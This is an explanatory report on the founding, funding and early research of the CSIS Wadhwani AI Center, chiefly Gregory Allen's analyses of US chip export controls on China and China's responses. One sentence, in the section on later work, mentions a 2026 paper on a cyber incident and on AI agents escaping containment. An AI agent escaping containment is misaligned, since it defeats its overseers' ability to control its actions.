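# The CSIS Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies: Its Founding and First Year, 2023

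## How the center was founded: people, money and mission

The Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies is a research center inside the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. It opened on April 3, 2023, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee. Gregory C. Allen, a former Defense Department official, was its first director. The center is now called the Wadhwani AI Center.

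David Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded CSIS in 1962, according to ChinaFile's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*. John Hamre became its president and chief executive in 2000 and still held the post when the Wadhwani Center opened. CSIS calls itself bipartisan and nonprofit. It takes no institutional policy positions, so its reports carry only their authors' views.

Think tanks research public policy and try to get their findings to policymakers. According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, an analysis of think tank funding, think tank scholars speak to the press, advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for congressional hearings, testify at them and sometimes help draft the law. By the same analysis, the House of Representatives called on CSIS for testimony more often than on any other think tank over two recent sessions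 of Congress.

Allen joined CSIS a year before the center was founded. CSIS (2022) announced on April 14, 2022 that he would direct a new AI Governance Project. He came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office charged with speeding up the military's use of AI, where he was director of strategy and policy. There he oversaw the Defense Department's AI strategy, worked on its AI ethics rules, and met with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. Earlier, he ran market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin. His degrees are in political science, public policy and business.

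### The October 7 controls

Six months into the job, Allen published the paper that made export controls his subject, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced a set of controls aimed at China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them.

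The Commerce Department had introduced part of the policy early. In letters disclosed on September 1, it restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China by Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers. Critics thought this would backfire by giving Chinese chip designers the customers they had been unable to win from Nvidia. Allen accepted this reasoning but thought it applied only to the September restrictions, because he read the October rules as also blocking the ways a Chinese competitor could grow.

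He described four restrictions, each blocking the way around the one before it. China could no longer buy the best AI chips. To design their own, Chinese firms would need American design software. To manufacture those designs, they would need a factory full of American equipment, and to build that equipment themselves, they would need American components.

BIS set a threshold for the chips based on raw computing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule applied only to chips that met both parts. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips joined together. Video game consoles also contain powerful parallel processors, but these work alone, and the administration was willing to let China keep buying them. Allen added that the government planned to keep the threshold fixed as chips elsewhere improved,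 so that China's disadvantage would grow every year without a new rule.

The controls on chip design software rely on two legal instruments that recur throughout the history of these controls. The first, the Entity List, names foreign companies and organizations to which US exports need a license, which BIS often refuses. About 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organizations were already on BIS's lists of restricted parties, so they could not expect a license for American design software. They might still use pirated copies or copies bought before the ban. The second instrument, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, addresses this by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American equipment, so a plant in Taiwan that accepted an order for a high-end Chinese AI chip would risk losing its own supply of tools.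 For organizations on the Entity List, the bar on foreign manufacture covered all chips.

Process node, another term needed to understand the limits on factory equipment, is a label, in nanometers (nm), for a generation of chip manufacturing. A smaller number means a more advanced generation. Makers of NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, instead measure progress by the number of layers they stack, so a higher number is more advanced.

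| What the rules covered | Where the restriction began |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 300 trillion operations per second, together with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second |
| Equipment for logic chips, which do the computing | 16 nm node and anything more advanced |
| Equipment for DRAM, or short-term memory | 18 nm node and anything more advanced |
| Equipment for NAND, or long-term memory | 128 layers and above |

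SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had only that year begun mass production at 14 nm, which Intel reached in 2014. Factories that were already more advanced than the controls allowed, such as SMIC's 14 nm line and the best plants of the memory maker YMTC, also lost access to older and more general equipment. Allen thought the U.S. government was trying to put those lines out of business. He doubted that smuggled machines would help much, because chip tools need constant attention from the supplier's engineers. But he considered stockpiling a large unknown, because Chinese companies had seen controls coming and had been buying far more equipment than they needed.

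Earlier American policy had tried to restrict sales to the Chinese military while allowing commercial ones. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and the university kept building leading supercomputers with them. Beijing meanwhile pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of making the best commercial technology available to the armed forces. The October rules no longer distinguished between military and civilian buyers. The license requirement for high-end AI chips applied to any buyer operating in China, even an American company with a data center there. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, which made the requirement in practice a ban on sales to China. Washington had long tried to stay two process nodes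 ahead of China, but now it wanted to push Chinese manufacturing below the level it had already reached.

Allen's CSIS paper explains the policy, which he described as "strangling with an intent to kill", and argues for it. His criticisms were that it did not go far enough or had too little support. Chinese companies could buy chips for data centers in third countries and smuggle them home. Cambricon, a capable Chinese AI chip designer, was not yet on the Entity List. The United States had acted alone, although Japan, South Korea and European countries also held strong positions in the supply chain. BIS had a far harder job and, in his view, far too small a budget for it. SEMICON Taiwan's speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*, quotes *The Economist* as saying that this paper and a 2024 sequel were central to making US policy. Such biographies are promotional, but the paper did give Allen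 a subject and a public position on it before the center existed.

### The launch

CSIS (2023) announced the center on April 3, 2023, with Allen as founding director. The stated mission was to give policymakers research, analysis and recommendations on fast-moving technologies "and their impacts on U.S. national security". AI came first, but the announcement also mentioned biotechnology, advanced computing and semiconductors. CSIS promised a board of advisors and said Allen would recruit staff.

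At an online event the same day, Allen and Wadhwani explained what they wanted from the center. According to MeriTalk, Wadhwani thought that China was ahead of the United States in using AI and that American strategy and regulation had fallen behind even before generative AI. He wanted a Washington think tank to combine technical research with policy advice. Allen said the government should understand the technology, promote its adoption in public agencies and the wider economy, and protect the country from its dangers. He included accidents and unintended harms among those dangers, as well as deliberate misuse by individuals or states. AI safety was therefore part of the plan from the first day, within a program organized around national power.

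The half-day conference on May 9 had a similar slant. The agenda of CSIS's *Launch Conference* (2023) lists Alexander Macgillivray, deputy chief technology officer of the United States, as keynote speaker. Microsoft president Brad Smith, Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, and the CIA's chief technology officer delivered messages. A policy lead from Google, a managing director from Accenture and the head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, sat on the panel about governing AI. Allen then moderated a discussion of AI and warfare between two Defense Department officials. CSIS had advertised government leaders, industry executives and AI scholars, but nobody on the agenda represented a university.

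On May 18 CSIS (2023) named Daniel Roelker chief technology adviser. Roelker, who was then running a space startup, had led more than 350 software engineers at SpaceX and before that had built a $350 million portfolio of offensive cyber research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He brought the engineering background that Allen lacked. On June 6 CSIS (2023) announced John Costello as deputy director, although he had already moderated the governance panel under that title in May. Costello had been the first chief of staff of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. His experience as deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security at the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was more relevant to a center that would write about chip controls.

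### Who paid

CSIS has named different donors for the founding gift. In its April 3 press release, it credited a $5 million commitment from Wadhwani himself, as a trustee, but gave no period for the payments. On the page for that day's event, *Launch Event* (2023), it credited "a generous donation from the Wadhwani Foundation", the nonprofit he started in 2000 to promote jobs and small businesses. It also thanked a "Wadhwani Charitable Foundation" for supporting the event. The difference may only reflect which account the money came from, but it affects where to look for the gift, because CSIS lists individual and foundation donors separately.

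The May agenda listed Wadhwani as founder and chairman of SymphonyAI and executive chairman of ConcertAI. He therefore had a commercial stake in how Washington regulated AI, and he also sat on the board that governs CSIS. At the launch, he compared AI with electricity and airplanes, whose risks people manage through rules, and his remarks do not read like a campaign against regulation. Still, a center that advises the government on AI with money from the head of AI companies has a conflict of interest to manage, whatever the donor's intentions. The conflict looks slight on chip exports, since his companies sell software. It is more apparent in the debate over AI legislation, which the center joined that summer when Senator Chuck Schumer presented his principles at CSIS.

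Allen's work also had other philanthropic funding. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for the October 2022 paper. For the May 2023 report on China's microchip strategy, CSIS acknowledged only general support to the institution. For the October 2023 report on Huawei, it also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives much of its money to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

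The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a $291,000 grant to CSIS for general support of the AI Governance Project, which Allen had come to direct. The fund had approved $155,000 of that before the round ended. Six recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then took turns allocating it through an algorithm. This procedure favors a grant that one recommender is excited about over one that all of them mildly like, so the award is weak evidence of what AI safety funders in general thought of CSIS. Other recipients included technical safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center.

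The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes the money to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in its full list of grants, which shows no other award to CSIS in the rounds from 2021 to 2026. Tallinn showed further interest in export controls in 2024, when he gave the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, $300,000 for research relevant to BIS. A donor who fears advanced AI may welcome limits on the supply of chips for reasons that have little to do with China, and can easily agree with a defense strategist on this question. The sum was about 6 percent of Wadhwani's commitment.

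CSIS had dealt with AI safety funders before Allen arrived. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $118,307 for CSIS to plan possible projects on AI accidents in the context of technological competition. The award dates to September 2020, according to *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, a grant page published by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation.

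CSIS's main safeguard is disclosure. It commits in *Financial Information* to publish a list of donors every year and to name the backers of particular projects on the related publications and event pages. The list in *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more. CSIS also says in *Ethics & Accountability* that it has strict conflict-of-interest policies and does not lobby for any government, company or private interest.

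CSIS is fairly open about its funding by think tank standards. The Quincy Institute gave it four stars out of five for transparency, the highest score available to a think tank that publishes ranges instead of exact amounts. Of the 50 think tanks in the study, 18 disclosed almost nothing. CSIS ranked third in the study for money from Pentagon contractors, with at least $4.1 million between 2019 and 2023. The Quincy Institute campaigns against what it regards as a militarized foreign policy and chose its categories accordingly. It counted money from governments and defense companies but not from individuals, foundations or most technology firms, so its totals exclude gifts like Wadhwani's. It also cautioned that its figures do not show that funding caused any think tank to reach a particular conclusion.

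The most detailed published criticism of CSIS also concerns export policy, in this case for drones. *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence*, by the reporters Lipton and Williams (2016), draws on emails obtained through open records requests. WGBH (2016), which published the investigation with *The New York Times*, describes the case at length. General Atomics, the maker of the Predator drone, wanted to sell abroad as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down, and it gave CSIS tens of thousands of dollars. CSIS held closed meetings on drone policy for military and State Department officials, with a General Atomics lobbyist on the invitation lists. CSIS's February 2014 report favored easier exports, and its lead author then took the recommendations to Defense Department officials and congressional staff. A year later the State Department eased its rules and gave final approval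 to a sale of unarmed Predators to the United Arab Emirates.

Hamre replied that CSIS represents no donor before any government office and told the reporters, "We do not lobby." CorpWatch's *General Atomics Funded U.S. Think Tank That Promoted Increased Drone Exports* reports that he also denied the General Atomics money had been for the project, but notes that the report itself thanked the company. The State Department called the change a considered government policy, and the reporters acknowledged that CSIS was one voice among many. The emails establish access and a shared goal, but not that the author would have written something else without the money.

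General Atomics stood to gain from what CSIS recommended, but the chip papers are different. The controls that Allen endorsed cost Nvidia and other American companies sales, and neither Schmidt Futures nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund sells chips. The phrase "general support" is more open to criticism, because it covers a pool of corporate, government and private donors, and a reader of the May 2023 report cannot tell whose money paid for it.

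### After Allen

On November 4, 2025, CSIS named Aalok Mehta to succeed Allen as director (CSIS, 2025). Mehta had led policy on responsible AI at Google and had overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. Before that, he worked at the White House and the Federal Communications Commission. CSIS gave him an agenda that extends beyond chips and China to data centers, AI models and their applications, the effects of AI on work, and the governance of AI amid international competition.

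Allen stayed for a time as a senior adviser. He then announced his departure in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, an episode of the CSIS show he had founded, and handed over hosting to Mehta. He now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research, which studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. Joseph Dunford, a retired general, succeeded Hamre as chief executive of CSIS in 2026, according to iMEdD's *Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)*.

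The center's recent work deals more directly with the conduct of AI companies. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), written in August 2026, covers a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what Washington should do when AI agents escape containment. Mehta found deep flaws in the security practices of the leading AI developers, including his former employer, and in the regulatory structures that oversee them.

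## The May 2023 report on China's microchip strategy

In May 2023, a month after the center opened, Allen published *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a CSIS report on how China was responding to the October 7 controls. He argued that Beijing had decided to pursue self-reliance in chips years before the controls, that the controls made this goal much harder to achieve, and that China had few good ways to retaliate.

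Allen drew on dozens of interviews with chip executives and with American and foreign officials. He also used Chinese government publications, leaders' speeches and commentary by Chinese experts. His argument about China's motives rests mostly on these documents, but some of the boldest judgements and one of the main forecasts rest on the interviews. The interviewees he quotes are anonymous, so readers cannot check what they said or tell what stake they had.

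### ZTE and the turn to self-reliance

ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had broken US sanctions by selling Iran equipment that contained American chip technology. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $1.2 billion fine, but in early 2018 the US government caught it violating the settlement and making false statements. In April the government barred it from buying American-designed chips. Many of these chips are written into international telecom standards, so ZTE had no substitute. Its production stopped, and within months it was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at the personal request of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

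Allen dated China's turn to self-reliance from this episode and offered three kinds of evidence. The first was research into China's weak points. In July 2018 the science ministry's official newspaper ran a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies for which China depended on American, Japanese and European suppliers. Seven of them concerned semiconductors.

The second kind was leaders' speeches. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior leaders that the ZTE ban was a disaster China must not let happen again. The same month Xi said that foreign protectionism was forcing China onto "the road of self-reliance", a phrase that state media cut from their international editions. In April 2020 he added the goal of making foreign production chains depend on China, so that the threat of cutting off supply would deter other countries.

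The third kind was the conduct of Chinese companies and the government. Companies began stockpiling chips and tools in these years, with heavy government support, and foreign suppliers labeled the orders "non-market demand". The central government had launched a $21 billion chip fund in 2014 and added $35 billion in 2019. Its subsidies now favored replacing foreign suppliers over pursuing the most profitable products. A July 2020 State Council policy treated imported chipmaking equipment as a temporary necessity.

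Allen concluded that the 2022 controls had added little to China's motive for self-reliance. When a country exploits its hold over a technology, its customers normally look for other suppliers. In his view, the United States was already facing most of that reaction. A senior American official told him that "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" before October 7. Allen therefore argued that Washington should stop trying to talk China out of self-reliance and instead make sure that China's effort failed.

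The evidence shows convincingly that China's leaders saw dependence on American chips as a security threat well before 2022. It is less convincing on whether ZTE was the single turning point, because the chip fund and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 are both older, and Allen listed other shocks from the same years, including the sanctions on Huawei and the trade war. The evidence also does not show how much the October 2022 controls added to China's motive, since nearly all of it dates from 2018 to 2020 and most of it concerns the government. Chinese chip plants were less committed than the government, and Allen reported that they hesitated to buy Chinese tools because foreign ones worked better. He also quoted an American executive who thought Washington's actions were "plenty frightening" enough to drive Chinese firms away from American suppliers. If that executive was right, the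 controls gave the customers that Chinese toolmakers needed more reason to leave American suppliers.

Four of Allen's CSIS colleagues, Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco, take this view in the 2026 paper *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. They agree that China had long wanted to reduce its dependence, but argue that American restrictions led it to speed up significantly and got less committed Chinese actors to join the effort. Their example is chip design software. When Washington restricted sales to China for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to local software companies, and the urgency continued after the restriction ended.

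Allen (2025) returned to the question in his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He granted that export controls since ZTE had increased China's desire for local equipment, but denied that this proves the controls sped up China's progress. He cited an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, which he read as showing that technical and market complexity predict China's progress in each segment better than export controls do. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States applied no controls.

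The distinction between desire and progress is fair, but in 2023 he made a different argument, that the desire could hardly grow. He now points to the memory maker YMTC, which began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time, although no significant controls yet applied to the company. This supports his view that the shift began early. But it also suggests that companies respond strongly to the fear of controls, and the October 2022 rules gave many more of them reason to fear controls.

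Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that each power's strategy in the technology contest depends on its internal features, such as its constitution, its legal institutions and the relationship between government and industry. If they are right, a history of American provocations and Chinese responses leaves out much of what determines Chinese policy.

### Every step at once

Allen's second claim was that export controls had made China's task harder. Japan and the Netherlands had announced their own equipment controls in March 2023, and together with the American rules these covered nearly every type of advanced chipmaking tool. Before October 2022, a Chinese toolmaker could make progress in etching, which carves the circuit pattern into the silicon, while Chinese plants imported the machines that print the pattern. Under the new controls, a Chinese etching machine for advanced chips would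 be nearly useless until China could make all the other machines too. Allen compared this to an airliner, which cannot fly with engines but no wings.

China would also have to do this with hardly any foreign customers, a disadvantage Allen explained using export discipline, an idea from development economics. Officials who subsidize an industry do not know which firms will use the money well, and firms with political connections will try to capture it. Export discipline addresses both problems by tying support to success in foreign markets. Foreign buyers have no reason to favor a badly run company for its political connections, so officials can judge a company by its export sales. Demanding customers also teach their suppliers how to improve.

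Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built up their industries this way in the twentieth century. China's export boom came after it joined the World Trade Organization, which bans export subsidies, so its incentives were less closely tied to performance. China relied more on foreign companies that built factories there and brought capital, technology and management.

The controls weakened both channels. Foreign engineers could no longer advise Chinese firms on advanced equipment, and most of China's advanced toolmakers were on the Entity List, which made them risky suppliers. Apple canceled a plan to buy memory chips from YMTC for the iPhone. Allen expected more waste as a result, in an industry that was already wasteful. In the first eight months of 2022, before the controls, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed. Prosecutors were also pursuing several leaders of the national chip fund for corruption.

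He did not think failure was certain. China's home market is large enough for domestic competition to weed out weak firms, as it had in internet services. Its leaders had also been willing to waste enormous sums on electric cars before companies such as BYD emerged.

### Aims, tactics and gaps in the rules

Allen ascribed four aims to China: to reduce its exposure to foreign pressure, to deter more of it, to make other countries depend on China, and to gain the economic and military benefits of AI. He thought commentators paid too much attention to retaliation, which was only a means to deterrence. He described five tactics:

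- Evading the controls, through smuggling and other routes to foreign technology.
- Dividing the United States from its allies. South Korea mattered most, because its toolmakers were well ahead of China's and it had not joined the controls.
- Acquiring know-how through espionage and recruitment. Taiwanese officials told Allen that Chinese chip designers would often pay engineers 500 percent more than they could earn at home.
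- Pressing Chinese firms to buy Chinese, starting with older generations of chips and tools.
- Retaliating, at first by holding up mergers that involved American chip companies and by opening a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips.

He also found three gaps in the American rules. AI chips are small and easier to smuggle than factory equipment, although he knew of no confirmed case since October 7 and doubted that smugglers could supply enough for large AI models. He worried more about cloud access. Because the rules depended on a chip's location, a Chinese company could legally install chips at a subsidiary in India and let its programmers in China use them over the internet. Chinese buyers could also buy Nvidia chips designed to fall just under the limits, with a loss of performance that the researcher Lennart Heim put at less than 10 percent.

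Later forecasts support his ranking of the first two. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. These forecasts predate the American rules of November 2026, which target both routes.

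### Micron, gallium and rare earths

Allen expected Micron to fail its review and thought China would probably shut it out of a memory market worth $3.3 billion a year to the company. Chinese regulators did rule against Micron in late May 2023, but they banned its chips only from critical infrastructure, a narrower penalty than he had expected. Allen acknowledged in a July essay for TIME, *China Is Striking Back in the Tech War With the U.S* (2023), that there was no sign of a wider ban.

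In July 2023, China also announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Allen called this a warning shot. Both metals are by-products of mining other minerals, so companies elsewhere could start producing them. Several chip companies expected no material effect.

Allen took a similar view of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China had more than 60 percent of the world's mining capacity for them and more than 80 percent of its refining capacity. He thought other countries could replace this supply if they had the political will, whereas China lacked the technology to replace American chips. A cutoff would set off a rush to open new mines and refineries, as it had when China restricted sales to Japan in 2010. In the May report he judged that Beijing had so far concluded that a cutoff would do more harm than good.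 In the July essay he went further, writing that China could hurt the United States and its allies only "by hurting themselves even more".

The record to that point supported his view. During the trade war of 2019 and 2020, Beijing threatened to restrict rare earths but never did, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out. That changed in December 2024, when China banned exports of several minerals, including gallium and germanium, to the United States a day after Washington announced new chip controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

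According to Allen's CSIS colleagues, China responded to Trump's tariffs in April 2025 by requiring licenses to export several rare earths. In mid-May, after new American guidance on Huawei's AI chips, it stopped rare-earth exports to every country. The United States then restricted exports of chip design software and other goods. In June China agreed to issue licenses, and the United States lifted its new restrictions and allowed licensed sales of an Nvidia AI chip. In late September the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its restricted lists. Two weeks later China announced rare-earth export controls that, like the Foreign Direct Product Rule, applied to goods made in other countries.

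That round ended in a truce after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule for a year, and China suspended its October measures and the ban on gallium and germanium. China kept its April 2025 licensing system, as the Washington think tank FDD (2025) noted. GMF's *The Trump-Xi Summit* predicted Beijing would conclude that its strategy of escalating had worked.

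Allen's forecast therefore failed on its most important point, because China used rare earths as leverage and Washington gave up an export control. His argument about substitutes may still hold over a longer period, and an essay in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, argues that America's hold on chips would outlast China's hold on rare earths. But new mines and refineries take years to build, while a cutoff does harm at once, and the two governments settled in 2025, long before it could matter whose hold would last longer. The precedent Allen cited also gives his argument little support. China's earlier restrictions on exports to Japan were supposed to have set off the search for alternatives, yet when China restricted exports to Japan again in January 2026, more than fifteen years later, rare-earth shipments fell 78 percent in two months.

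Both suspensions are still in place. In November 2026 China extended the one on rare earths to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The one on gallium and germanium now runs to January 27, according to a state media report, Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but the ban on sales to American military users remains. China granted the second extension just after Washington tightened its chip rules. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

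### Chinese chip tools since 2023

The executives Allen interviewed expected Chinese firms to supply most new equipment for plants at the 90 nm node and older. They doubted that these firms could supply even 5 percent of the market at the more advanced 28 nm node within three years. That period ended in May 2026, but the available figures are not broken down by node.

Chinese tools made up about 35 percent of the equipment installed at chip plants in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The South Korean newspaper ETNews put the share at about 23 percent of money spent in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026). Both figures are averages and could combine a high share at 90 nm with a very low one at 28 nm.

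*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, compiles world market shares for 2025, which are another clue.

| Type of tool | Chinese firms' share of world market, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Polishing (chemical mechanical planarization) | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition, which lays down thin films of material | 9.8% |
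| Lithography, which prints the circuit pattern | 0.2% |

The world market includes the most advanced plants in Taiwan and South Korea, where Chinese toolmakers had little prospect of finding customers. Their share of etching tools among the plants that do buy from them must therefore be well above 10 percent, and the executives' 5 percent looks too low for etching tools. The executives' pessimism about lithography still looks justified. A plant needs both kinds of tool, so Allen's airliner comparison holds for any factory that has to do without foreign machines.

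He was less accurate about these companies' business prospects. He had argued that better foreign tools would make it hard for them to reach an efficient scale even in older generations of chips. In the first half of 2026, nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Record orders now extend into 2027 (Li 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*), although component shortages may delay deliveries.

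Gross margins mostly did not rise with revenue, for a reason that fits what Allen wrote about export discipline. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, the head of the industry's association describes dozens of firms fighting price wars with nearly identical products. About ten are developing lithography machines, and other categories often have more than ten or even twenty competitors. Such crowding could be expected in an industry without foreign buyers to sort the good firms from the bad. But the home market has begun to do some of the sorting, as Allen allowed it might. Naura and AMEC, two leading companies, both bought control of smaller firms in 2026. The insiders in the article also believe that American restrictions hastened the industry's growth, a view closer to that of Allen's colleagues than to his own.

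## Huawei's new phone and the October 2023 update to chip export controls

On August 29, 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G smartphone. American export controls had largely shut the company out of 5G phones since 2020. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the main processor, and SMIC manufactured it at the 7 nm node, which is much more advanced than the 16 nm threshold at which the October 7 controls began. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the sanctions had failed.

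In May, Allen had argued that the controls made advanced chips much harder for China to produce. In October, he conceded in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, had advanced its peak capability, although the policy aimed to push it back. He did not conclude that the controls were useless. The memory maker YMTC, for example, had given up plans for a 232-layer product, though perhaps only temporarily.

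### How SMIC reached 7 nm

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, three months before the controls. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. In Allen's account, SMIC needed practice with the machines it already had to move from mining chips to phone processors, but not necessarily more machines.

Earlier American rules had let SMIC buy chipmaking equipment. When the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it promised to refuse only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Almost no machine fits that description, because chip plants carry most of their equipment over from one generation to the next. Industry sources told Allen that sometimes more than 90 percent of it is reusable between 14 nm and the nodes below. Suppliers pointed this out in their license applications,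 which the Commerce Department frequently approved. Reuters counted 188 licenses, worth nearly $42 billion, approved for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Some machines that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia needed no license.

The December 2020 rule blocked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing chip patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes complete EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. SMIC used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which cannot print such fine patterns in one step. It therefore split each pattern into several coarser exposures, a technique explained in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had mass-produced 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. SMIC's method worked, but it was slower, less reliable and more expensive than using EUV.

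The October 7 controls were meant to degrade these production lines by cutting off spare parts and maintenance. But Japan's controls took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Dutch companies could still deliver machines under existing licenses until January 1, 2024. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen cited. His industry sources said South Korean firms were also supplying parts, repairs and training.

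It was less clear whether SMIC had broken the law to keep its production lines running. One source told Allen that illegal diversion of American parts and materials was "rampant", but others denied rumors that complete machines were also being diverted. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of buying tools for 28 nm production and using them at 7 nm. Allen quoted the accusation at length, noted that nobody had proved it, and called for an investigation. He thought SMIC had clearly used American technology, since every 7 nm plant in the world depends on it.

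He doubted that BIS could identify shell companies as fast as Huawei and SMIC could create them. Congress was about to deny the bureau even a budget increase to match inflation, which he called a "shocking error".

Allen concluded that the United States had suffered nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy without getting all the benefits. Since 2018 it had alarmed Chinese companies enough to make them stockpile and replace American suppliers, then left them the means to do both. This seems hard to reconcile with his view in May that the October 7 controls had added little to China's motive for self-reliance. In an interview with The Wire China, he partly reconciled the two positions by saying that his criticism applied especially to the first Trump administration, but he also said that the original October 7 controls had the same effect.

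### How many phones

Allen calculated how many 7 nm chips SMIC might make. SMIC planned an eventual capacity of 35,000 wafers a month at its most advanced plant, and each wafer holds about 550 of Huawei's phone chips. That comes to 35,000 × 12 × 550, or 231 million chips a year, if every chip works.

Industry sources put SMIC's yield, the usable share of the chips on a wafer, at roughly 50 percent, compared with the 76 percent TSMC had reached at 7 nm in 2017. One source also told Allen that SMIC's two advanced plants had a combined capacity of 35,000 wafers a month and were using only about a third of it for 7 nm chips.

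| Wafers a month at 7 nm | Chips a year at full yield | Chips a year at 50 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (planned) | 231 million | about 115 million |
| About 11,700 (one third of that) | 77 million | about 38 million |

Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 and, according to analysts with ties to its suppliers, about 60 million in 2024. SMIC's reported capacity was therefore enough for 2023 but not for 2024. To supply 60 million phones, SMIC would have had to raise its yield to about 78 percent, slightly better than TSMC's early yield, or devote about 18,000 wafers a month to the chip. Allen's headline number understates the constraint that autumn, although his sources expected the two plants to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024.

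Low yield also raises costs. Allen assumed a price of $10,000 per wafer, or about $18 per chip if all 550 chips on the wafer work and $36 if half do. Subsidizing the entire planned output would cost $4.2 billion a year, which a government that had already put more than $100 billion into chips could afford.

Allen considered the phone less important than the AI chips SMIC might make. Two days before the launch, the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, said that Huawei's AI processors now matched Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so a single defect wastes more silicon, but Allen thought SMIC could still make perhaps 10 million a year, even at low yields. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, partly because programmers had built so much on its CUDA software. Allen warned that Chinese buyers would still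 choose Huawei's chips if US export controls made the chips Nvidia could sell in China slow enough.

### The new chip rules

BIS released its revision of the controls on October 17, 2023. The old rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia had made versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the same processing power but connections slower than 600 gigabytes per second. CSIS gives speeds of 400 gigabytes per second for the A100's replacement, the A800, and 300 for the H100's, the H800. Chinese developers reportedly lost 10 to 30 percent of performance when training large models on the new versions.

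The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test and introduced two measures:

- Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters

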